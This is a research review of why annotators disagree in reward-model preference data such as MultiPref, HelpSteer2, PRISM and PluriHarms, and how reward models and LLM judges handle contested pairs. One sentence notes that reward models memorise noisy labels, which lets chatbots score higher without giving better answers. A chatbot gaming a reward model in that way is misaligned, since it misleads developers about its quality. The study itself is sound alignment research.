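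The two datasets differ mainly because of their prompts. MultiPref includes requests from Anthropic's harmlessness data, while HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. A dataset of political questions would presumably produce a much higher share than either.

Even disagreements about refusals aren't always conflicts of values. One MultiPref prompt is about why Latinos are privileged, and both responses reject the premise. Annotators may share a view of the prompt and just find one reply more polite. But the categories describe how the responses differ, not the prompt's topic. If annotators split over a long and a short answer about abortion, the researchers might record the cause as verbosity, even though the prompt is value-laden.

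Describing disagreement in these datasets as mostly a conflict of values is therefore misleading. Many of the pairs are still contested, since it is reasonable to prefer either a short answer or a long one, but a chatbot can often resolve that kind of disagreement by asking the user how much detail they want. Asking the user can't resolve a dispute about whether to explain how to hit a dog, because that dispute is only partly about what the user wants.

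### Margins on divisive pairs

If a reward model learned how people divide, it would give contested pairs small margins. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Bradley–Terry models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained one version on majority labels and another on every annotator's label. For each test pair, they converted the margin into the probability that a person would prefer the response the model ranked higher. The averages were:

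| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

The model trained on MultiPref's majority labels was most confident about the pairs that divided people most strongly. Its average confidence on those pairs was 82%, which corresponds to a reward margin of about 1.5, while an evenly split pair should have a margin of 0.

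Training on all the labels reduced that average to 69%, which would be reasonable for a mixture of 3–1 and 2–2 splits. But confidence fell just as much on pairs with an agreed winner, where it should have stayed high, so the model had not learned to distinguish divisive pairs from the rest. It did slightly better on HelpSteer2, where its confidence was two to four points higher on agreed pairs than on diverging ones.

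Zhang and colleagues also tested whether small margins could identify the strongly divided pairs. A randomly chosen divided pair had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen other pair only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This held for their own single-score models and for two leading ones, from Skywork and Nvidia. Distributional reward models, which predict a spread of human judgments, did better.

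These results are evidence against the idea that disagreement causes flips by making margins small. In the illustrative model of flips, with s at 0.5, a margin of 1.5 reverses in about 1 in 700 rewordings. A margin of about 0.7, the average for pairs that annotators agree are tied, reverses in about 1 in 12. On average, then, the pairs most likely to flip are those that people consider equally good.

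Large margins on divisive pairs are a model failure, because the labels recorded the split among annotators and the model did not reproduce it. A better model could correct the error without any change to the labels. But the error could not occur if annotators always agreed, so the two explanations overlap, and there is no single answer in this case to whether the model or the labels are at fault.

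A single score can't represent every pattern of opinion. Suppose half of people strongly prefer long answers and half prefer short ones. A long answer and a short answer must then have equal scores. If a useful fact is added to the long answer and 95% of people prefer the new version to the original, its score must be about 2.9 higher. The scores then imply that 95% of people also prefer the improved long answer to the short one, but most people who want short answers would still choose the short one.

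Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, found that Bradley–Terry models trained on the share of votes for each response gave smaller margins than those trained on majority labels. They argue that such a model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. Zhang and colleagues' breakdown shows that smaller margins are not enough to identify disagreement, since margins can also shrink on pairs where annotators agree.

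Language models that compare responses directly have a similar problem. When Zhang and colleagues used one as a judge on MultiPref, it picked a winner about as often when annotators' preferences diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed on a winner (73.1%), but less often when they agreed on a tie (42.6%). When annotators had split over whether to comply or refuse, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A developer who relied on this judge would penalise a cautious chatbot for refusing requests when people disagree about whether it should comply.

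### Objective and subjective prompts

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of how a reward model performs on objective and subjective prompts. They took 25 response pairs from each of six datasets and had three annotators decide whether each prompt had one correct answer or several. The annotators also estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The reward model's predictions correlated with the average estimates at 0.80 on the 44 pairs with one correct answer, but at only 0.57 on the 106 pairs with several.

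The target was the share of people who prefer a response, so disagreement did not limit how accurate a model could be. If people divide evenly, the right prediction is five out of ten. But the model's average error was 26 percentage points on subjective prompts and 16 on objective ones. This suggests a fault in the model, although three people's guesses about public opinion are an imprecise standard.

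The comparison is too small to establish much more. The reward model was not trained on two of the six datasets, which supplied 32% of the subjective pairs but 23% of the objective ones. On the four datasets used in training, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69. By a standard test, a gap at least that large would occur about 9% of the time if there were no real difference. The reward model was a small DeBERTa model, much weaker than current ones.

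Padmakumar and colleagues then retrained the model without collecting new human labels. They had Llama 3 judge each training pair ten times and required a wider margin when its judgments were unanimous. The correlation on subjective prompts rose from 0.57 to 0.63, so at least some of the original shortfall was avoidable. The correlation on objective prompts barely changed.

Later tests, such as the comparison by Jia and colleagues, also found weak performance on subjective requests, but they had only one vote per comparison, so it's unclear whether the labels or the models were responsible. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which introduced WritingPreferenceBench, gives clearer evidence of a model flaw. Accuracy on the benchmark varied by genre from 18.2% to 92%. Divided labels pull accuracy towards 50%, so a score of 18% suggests that the model had learned to prefer the writing people liked less,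 unless the genre had very few pairs.

### Pairs that a reward model fails to learn

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, looked for human labels that a reward model fails to reproduce even after training on them. They compared a small OpenAssistant reward model before and after it was trained on Anthropic's 160,800 helpful and harmless pairs. The training raised its agreement with the labels from 57% to 74%. On the other 26% of pairs, the model preferred the response the annotator had rejected. Before this training, it had ranked about a third of those pairs the way the annotator had.

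To find out how the misranked pairs differed, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 label whether each response was helpful and harmless. It gave both responses the same labels on 73% of all pairs. Where it rated one response higher, its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked correctly, but on only 34% of the pairs that both had ranked wrongly. The errors were therefore concentrated in pairs where the responses were hard to distinguish or the rejected response seemed better.

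Revel and colleagues acknowledge that either noisy human comparisons or an inaccurate reward model could explain the misranked pairs. Each pair had only one label, so they couldn't measure disagreement among people. GPT-4's verdicts suggest that some of the labels were mistakes, but GPT-4 and the reward model might share a bias. Showing the misranked pairs to several new annotators would help distinguish these explanations. If most of them agreed with the original annotator, both models would be wrong.

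They also had a language model rewrite about 1% of the pairs in a different tone. Agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of losing a correct ranking rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive. A preference for cheerful wording is a defect in the model, though these effects are small.

The scores for the two responses in a pair were often very close, and Revel and colleagues point out that a small change could reverse such a ranking. These close scores fit the small-margin explanation of flips better than Zhang and colleagues' results do. However, they don't show that people disagreed. Much of the text in each of Anthropic's pairs is identical, and when Revel and colleagues read some of the pairs, they often couldn't tell the responses apart either.

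### Noise or signal

Researchers disagree about whether to treat label disagreement as noise or as information. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) points out that Bradley–Terry training implicitly treats different people's labels as noisy estimates of a single true preference. *CleanRM* (2026) explicitly assumes that each label may differ from a true preference, at a rate that varies from pair to pair, and uses a few clean labels to recover that preference. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models memorise noisy labels, which lets chatbots score higher without giving better answers.

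The best argument for noise is that people often choose differently when they see the same comparison again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. If individuals are this inconsistent, annotators could disagree on many pairs even if they share the same values.

Methods that treat disagreement as noise can also produce better models. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators was, used the estimates in training, and reported better chatbots. But a language model judged the improvement, and such judges may themselves favour majority tastes.

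A low reliability score may also reflect an unpopular preference. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated an average reliability of 0.646 for annotators in MultiPref and 0.617 in HelpSteer2. Two perfectly consistent camps, with 65% of annotators in one and 35% in the other, could produce an average near 0.65, because the method would treat the smaller camp's disagreement as error and score its members near 0 and the others near 1. But most MultiPref annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, which fits ordinary errors better than two fixed camps. It also fits annotators whose tastes match the majority's on some pairs but not on others.

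Xu and colleagues argue that variation in labels is worth preserving for its own sake, because it records the range of human values. They compare preserving it to a court publishing dissenting opinions alongside its binding ruling. No experiment on accuracy could refute this view, but acting on it requires knowing which labels express a value and which are mistakes, which they accept is difficult in practice.

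The case for treating disagreement as signal is strongest when picking a single winner discards answers that people find acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They had 20 Malaysians judge whether responses to 107 value-laden prompts were acceptable, with three people judging three responses to each prompt. For 79% of prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people. Training a reward model on a single winner would count the other accepted responses as losers.

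This figure is weaker evidence of differing cultural perspectives than it appears. If participants had accepted responses at random, at their actual overall rate of 65%, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. Their written reasons are better evidence, because they show that some discarded responses reflected coherent local or practical views. The experiment also shows that a forced choice can hide when someone was happy with both answers.

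Some experimental evidence suggests that discarding disagreement does harm. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared ways of combining people's ratings before training. Keeping every rating reduced the chatbot's toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and using only items with full consensus by 0.039. But keeping every rating also provides more training examples than requiring consensus does. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, and it helps whether people differ in their values or merely make mistakes.

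Differences between groups would be better evidence of signal. Jha examined the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. That could suggest that the groups want different things, but chance could produce a similar result. Ignoring ties, if every annotator in both groups independently had an 82% chance of choosing the more popular response, the groups would choose opposite winners on about 9% of such pairs.

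Fang and colleagues' results suggest that the best way to treat disagreement depends partly on the test. With MultiPref data and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, training on majority labels gave 75.9% accuracy on RewardBench, against 71.7% for vote shares. On PPE Preference, which consists of ordinary users' choices, vote shares did better, with 59.3% against 57.1%. Majority voting may remove errors that matter when there is a right answer, but lose information about what people like. But with a third dataset, HelpSteer3, vote shares did better on both tests.

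Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that the cause of disagreement depends on the task. When annotators count how often a name appears in a document, any disagreement is an error. When they decide whether a sentence is religious speech, their own beliefs affect the answer. Most people would classify "Easter is a Christian holiday" as factual, but they may disagree about a sympathetic remark that ends with "Bless them!" Kraus and Kroll add that subjective tasks contain errors too, so researchers should improve the instructions and run pilot studies before treating the remaining disagreement as a difference of opinion.

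Instructions can also be too strict. Kraus and Kroll describe a project in which researchers defined television violence so precisely that annotators agreed closely, but the labels no longer matched what viewers mean by violence. *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Classifying tasks this way is useful only if researchers can tell how subjective a task is without relying on the disagreement. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes the risk of circular reasoning, in which researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then use that subjectivity to justify the disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, instead distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation. Researchers can seldom tell which kind is present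 from a few labels per item. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which argues that majority labels make hate-speech classifiers overconfident, acknowledges that a 2–1 split in its data could mean either that annotators had different standards or that one misread the post.

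## Studies that ask the same annotator twice

When one of three annotators dissents, asking all three again can help to show why. An annotator who misread the post will probably answer differently the second time, while one with a different standard should give the same answer. Comparing annotators only with each other can't reveal this, however many labels there are, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026). Suppose annotators must choose between A and B, and half of the labels favour each. At least three kinds of population could produce this result:

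| What the annotators are like | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn and leans a different way each time | 50% | 50% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice | 50% | 50% |

Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement with a quantity called τ. Count each choice of A as 1 and each choice of B as −1, and imagine averaging the answers each person would give if asked many times. τ is the variance of these averages across people. It is 0 if everyone is torn and 1 if people form two equal camps that never waver. The proof shows that:

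disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = τ / 2

Repeat ratings can't distinguish the cases in the first and third rows of the table. To make that distinction, annotators need a "no preference" option.

The formula assumes that people's underlying views stay the same between sessions and that their first answer doesn't influence their second. Annotators who remember what they said may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes a weak preference look firm. Estimating τ for a single pair of responses also takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues used 512 one-off labels per question and up to 64 repeats in their simulations. Averaging over many pairs is more practical, and the formula also holds for those averages.

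### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers have two main explanations for why people change their answers. The first is that they had no opinion. Converse's 1964 study led to the idea of a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no view but wants to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues summarise later evidence for non-attitudes. Answers shift a lot when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option, and non-attitudes don't predict people's behaviour or fit their views on related issues.

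The second explanation is that people form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference in 1995. Constructed preferences depend on how the researcher asks. People may choose one of two options but rate the other higher, and they choose differently when they hear about a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate.

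The two explanations have different consequences for a reward model. Someone who would choose A 75% of the time has a weak preference, which a model could represent with a margin of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such answers can be reasonable. But a non-attitude gives the model nothing to learn, and if the answers depend on the wording or order of the responses, the model may learn the same dependence.

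Repeat ratings also don't show whether annotators understand the question differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will repeat their answers reliably, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

### Similar items in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the responses on a slider from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Many of the prompts were chosen to be borderline.

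Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM and PluriHarms for similar items that the same person had rated, because neither dataset was designed to ask people the same thing twice. They used software to score how similar two texts were, with 1 meaning identical, and required a score of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

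These percentages overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, so in most cases the annotator was rating different text. In PluriHarms, all 673 comparisons came from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues thought that the two prompts in four of those pairs should get different ratings. In 106 of the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent, the annotator gave the higher rating to the prompt that the researchers also considered more harmful.

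Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. According to their appendix, the 19.9% is based on 683 pairs and the 56.4% on a much larger pool of 43,933, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. They don't explain how they widened the pool, but they may have included pairs of different responses to the same prompt. Each PRISM conversation began with up to four models responding to one prompt, and the dataset's published totals imply roughly 42,000 pairs of such responses. If these make up most of the pool, scores 15 points apart would mostly show that people preferred one answer to another, not that they had changed their minds.

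### Forty-four repeated exchanges

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM ratings in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. This left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points, which they sorted into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | One annotator's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
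| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 |

The researchers chose each category by reading the exchange and judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. All 25 non-attitudes involved factual questions or routine remarks such as greetings and thanks. Only four of the 44 cases were value-laden, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences, one as an unsettled view, and none as non-attitudes, although the paper's main argument is about values. This pattern is partly a product of the method, since the researchers considered the type of content when they chose a category. The paper's evidence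 of non-attitudes on moral questions comes from PluriHarms, where in 31 comparisons someone rated one prompt more than 15 points above another that the researchers considered more harmful. One annotator gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, though unusual values or confusion about the scale could also explain them.

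Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so the 44 cases don't show how often people gave an identical exchange the same score.

Some of the repeated ratings may have been made at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two responses from the same model, and a model sometimes writes the same response twice. Someone who sees two identical responses together may score them differently because the task seems to call for a difference. Other repeats may come from separate conversations, and the same response could suit one conversation better than another.

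### Equivalent prompts about harm

The PluriHarms data can be used to test whether rewording a prompt changes an annotator's score. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven pairs of prompts to be equivalent. For these pairs, the same annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. The share was 24.2% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 22.2% for two questions about reverse-engineering an app, and 5.0% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. One annotator scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0.

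The average ratings suggest that people may have read the two reactor requests as different questions. The request for a way to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms averaged 79.6, and the request for a plan to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown averaged 64.7. A lower rating for the second is reasonable if "maximise power" sounds less like sabotage. The two questions about the app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, so the wording had almost no overall effect, yet many individuals changed their ratings a lot. This is better evidence of inconsistency, although only one version specifies that the researcher won't exploit any weaknesses.

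Three pairs of prompts are too few to estimate how often wording changes people's judgments in general. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend independent checks. They also surveyed 15 people using two reworded pairs of harm prompts, and two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more.

### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

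Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the final verdicts on harm. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected for a random set of that person's ratings

Li and colleagues interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences, because an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. However, this part of the study doesn't compare repeated items, and the prompts within a theme aren't equally harmful. They generated eleven versions of each original prompt, from harmless to clearly dangerous, and selected their 150 prompts from the results, so a careful annotator should give different ratings to prompts in the same theme.

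The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are more permissive. But strict annotators could look consistent because their ratings reach the top of the scale. Someone who gives 100 to every prompt about child harm has no variance within that theme. Dividing by the variance of their other ratings doesn't solve this if they use the rest of the scale for other themes, because their ratio for child harm would still be 0. Someone who distinguished between bad and worse requests would get a higher ratio and look less consistent.

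To test how filtering annotators would change the verdicts, the paper simulated panels of five and took the majority's view of whether each prompt was harmful. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of verdicts, but that figure matches the sum of both counts. Only the first count measures the effect of removing inconsistent annotators, so the effect is closer to 11%.

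Even the 17 changes may have little to do with consistency. The more consistent half of the annotators were also stricter, so using only their ratings would tend to move borderline prompts from harmless to harmful. Panels of five also often disagree by chance on borderline prompts. Comparing the results with panels drawn from random halves of the annotators, and from halves matched for strictness, would help separate these effects.

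### Inattention and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks and answered consistently on clear-cut items. Demographic and psychological traits also explained almost none of it, so developers can't easily screen out inconsistent annotators. Attention checks don't catch every lapse, and the researchers attribute some of the 44 cases to careless reading. But the PluriHarms results partly support the argument. If people had simply moved the slider carelessly, the Goldman Sachs questions should have produced large differences about as often as the reactor requests did.

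A second objection is that better statistics could deal with the problem, for example by adding a reliability estimate for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that different causes of inconsistency need different remedies. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where it confuses people. This is persuasive in principle, but developers would need a reliable way to identify the cause, and the study relied on researchers' judgment to do so. They also argue that inconsistency isn't ordinary noise because it is biased towards permissive ratings, but this depends on the questionable ratio. They accept that nobody knows yet whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would produce better reward models.

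### The disagreement deconvolution

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier method that uses repeat labels to correct a model's measured performance. It assumes that each person has a primary label for an item, the one they would give most often if they could label it many times without remembering their earlier answers. The method tries to remove labels that people gave by mistake or on a whim, and keep the disagreement between primary labels.

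Their main example is a dataset of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, in which between four and ten people judged whether each comment was toxic. It includes about 100,000 repeat labels. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how often people depart from their primary label. If they do so with probability p, and independently each time, two labels from one person differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2. Few people labelled the same comment many times, so the researchers group comments by how divided the annotators were. Where 55% to 60% of annotators chose a given label, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of 17.6%.
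2. Correct the split. If 60% of labels for a comment are "toxic", the corrected share is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%.
3. Draw new labels for each comment from the corrected split. The researchers recommend at least ten.
4. Recalculate the model's performance, treating every new label as a correct answer for one person.

On the toxicity task, the correction lowered a real classifier's ROC AUC from 0.973 to 0.726. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gordon and colleagues' headline result is a similar drop, from 0.95 to 0.73, but the two figures come from different classifiers. The 0.95 is the best published score against majority labels, and the 0.73 is the corrected score of a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label.

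They present the imaginary classifier's score as the highest any model could achieve. This isn't quite right for ROC AUC, because the classifier gives only yes-or-no answers. A model that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic could score higher.

Without the correction for people's inconsistency, the imaginary classifier would have scored 0.70. Removing the unstable labels therefore helped only slightly, which suggests that most of the shortfall came from people who would stand by different answers. For example, two different people would disagree about the comment with 60% "toxic" labels 48% of the time. If everyone gave their primary label, the split would be 65 to 35, and two people would still disagree about 45% of the time. Instability adds little disagreement here, even though one person asked twice would give different answers about 29% of the time, because when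 opinion is this divided, mistakes create agreement between people almost as often as they remove it.

The calculation assumes that everyone labelling a group of comments is equally likely to slip. If 58% of people chose at random and the rest never changed their answer, people would still contradict themselves 29% of the time, but the average chance of a slip would be 29%, not 17.6%. The people choosing at random would have no primary label. The method therefore assumes that non-attitudes, which Ghafouri and colleagues want to find, don't exist.

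Gordon and colleagues tested the method on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had labelled the same comment at least three times, using the annotator's most common answer to approximate their primary label. The correction closed 35.5% of the gap between the original ROC AUC and the value calculated from those answers.

For datasets without repeat labels, they estimate p from how well patterns across annotators predict each person's labels. This is a poor substitute. On a set of web pages rated for adult content, repeat labels gave an average p of 5.4% and the substitute gave 22.6%. Like the reliability scores that some researchers give to annotators, it can count an unusual opinion as error.

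Inoshita later adapted the idea to emotion labels, using a statistical model in which each annotator sometimes labels at random. The adjusted data give the most cautious estimate of how much of a classifier's error is unavoidable, because disagreement caused by random labels no longer counts as real ambiguity.

### Repeated preferences and moral choices

Few studies deliberately ask people to compare the same AI responses twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten people compare responses to questions they had each asked ChatGPT in the past, then repeat the comparisons three days later. They made the same choice in 68% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called their choice "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but with only 75 comparisons, a gap that large could easily be due to chance. By Gordon and colleagues' formula, 68% consistency means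 that people depart from their usual choice about 20% of the time.

This kind of inconsistency limits the accuracy of even a reward model trained for a single user. If people repeat their strong preferences 73.9% of the time, a model that knew each person's usual choices perfectly would match between 74% and 85% of their labels. On strong preferences, the only ones tested, existing reward models averaged 58.8%, even with access to the user's stored memories, and a model designed for the task reached 72.8%. User inconsistency is unlikely to explain the existing models' low score, unless the ten people who returned were unusually consistent.

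In the largest study of repeated moral choices, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including their number of dependants, past violent crimes and expected years of life gained. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and details shuffled. The researchers analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. An earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), used a similar design with groups of 30 and 82 people.

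On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. The upper figure is about the same as the rate for choices between AI responses. People were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient, and less consistent when the considerations were more balanced. Those who took longer to answer and weighed more factors also changed their answers more often. We would expect the opposite if carelessness were the main cause, although the participants had all passed attention checks and chosen to keep returning.

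Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The models from different sessions agreed less as more time passed, and some people came to rely on fewer factors. These people may have worked out what they think, in which case their later answers are a better guide to their views and their earlier ones aren't merely noise. Others seemed to vary at random. Choices alone can't show which kind of change occurred, and the formula for τ assumes that neither person's underlying view has changed.

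People can also be inconsistent when no values are involved. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), one annotator sorted outdoor images by visibility and relabelled 232 of them three months later. The annotator changed 54% of the exact labels, but 94% of the images with a visibility label both times stayed within one category of the original. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of AI responses were on a five-point scale, and no repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. Agreement between those annotators was low, with an alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity. These results don't establish that the annotators held stable but different views, because alpha counts one-point differences as disagreement and the consistency test didn't. To measure lasting disagreement, researchers have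 to apply the same standard to repeat ratings by one annotator and ratings by different annotators.

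## Whether models and people falter on the same items

Asking annotators twice shows how firmly each person holds a preference. Another approach is to check whether models have trouble with the same items as people. If careful people divide over an item and models do too, the likely cause is something about the item, such as vague wording or a question with several defensible answers. If people agree easily and a model gets the item wrong, the fault is probably in the model. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) relies on the second inference. Nine people rated 300 AI-generated responses, and the correlation between any two people's ratings averaged 0.967, so where language models rated those responses very differently, disagreement among people was unlikely to be the main reason.

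The first inference is less secure. An item can be hard for everyone and still have one right answer. For example, a long multiplication is hard for both a person in a hurry and a small language model. People and models can also struggle with the same item for different reasons. A reader may lose track of a long contract, while a model misreads one rare term in it. And because language models learn from human writing, they can pick up common human mistakes.

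### Political texts that divide coders

Nakamura, Tan and Yean tested these ideas on a large scale in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. They took one concept, such as negative campaigning, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all doctoral students, decided whether each text was an example of the concept, without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, followed the same written instructions, known as a codebook.

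Agreement among the researchers, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, where they had to decide whether routine thanks and praise counted. In the seven studies with an alpha above 0.4, the researchers' agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and their agreement with every model except Mistral was between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, their agreement with each other averaged 0.28, and their agreement with those same models was between 0.29 and 0.44. Some of the low figures come from skewed labels, so comparing individual texts is more informative.

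Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder at a time. They called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't, then checked how often the models matched the third coder. They also measured how much the models disagreed with one another.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Models match the third coder, clear texts | 0.89 | 0.81 |
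| Models match the third coder, ambiguous texts | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement between models, coders unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement between models, coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Random slips by the coders can't explain the fall between the first two rows if they are equally common on every text, because a disagreement between two coders would then be unrelated to how well a model matches the third. But the fall could still come from the coders alone, since no model can reliably match a coder who is guessing. The last two rows address this by comparing models only with each other. The measure, 2p(1 − p), is roughly the chance that two models differ, where p is the share of models that apply the label. Models were about three times as likely to differ on texts where the coders disagreed as on texts where they agreed.

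Some of the clear texts did divide people, because when three coders split two to one, setting aside the dissenter leaves two who agree. A correction based on the numbers of unanimous and split texts suggests that models matched a unanimous verdict about 93% of the time in the first group of studies and 90% in the second. Many of the remaining mismatches are probably model errors, although three coders can also agree by chance.

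The coders were the researchers themselves, not specialists in every subject, which might matter. They therefore recruited five specialists for two of the studies and gave them the ten texts on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the high-agreement texts and 60% on the low-agreement texts, so expertise did not settle the difficult cases. Across all 14 studies, 165 online workers also disagreed more on the texts on which the models disagreed.

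Even so, people and models may find texts hard for different reasons. Nakamura and colleagues tried to predict disagreement from features of the texts. The coders disagreed significantly more on longer texts, but the link between length and disagreement among models was not statistically significant.

### Changing the prompt or the codebook

Nakamura and colleagues tested how much the wording of the instructions mattered by running seven of the models with 64 versions of each prompt, made by including or omitting each of six components, such as the definition and the classification rules. Six of the seven models changed their labels significantly more on texts the human coders disagreed on. For GPT-OSS-20B, in the studies with higher human agreement, disagreement between prompts rose from 0.041 on unanimous texts to 0.165 on split ones. Mistral was the exception, with 0.186 on unanimous texts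 and 0.173 on split ones. Its labels were highly sensitive to the prompt even on texts people found easy, which points to a weakness in the model.

This result comes closest to testing whether flips cluster on divisive items, but omitting the classification rules removes information rather than just rewording the prompt, so a model could reasonably change its answer. Running the same prompt ten times, with some randomness in the output, avoids this problem. In that test, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 11% of unanimous texts and 41% of split ones. Two other models showed a significant difference in the same direction, and four did not.

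The codebook experiment tested whether unclear instructions had caused the disagreement. In one task, coders had to decide whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The researchers added clearer definitions, stricter rules and guidance for mixed cases, then labelled the same texts again. Their agreement with each other, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement between people and most of the recent models also rose, with several models reaching 0.54 to 0.64, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the more detailed rules.

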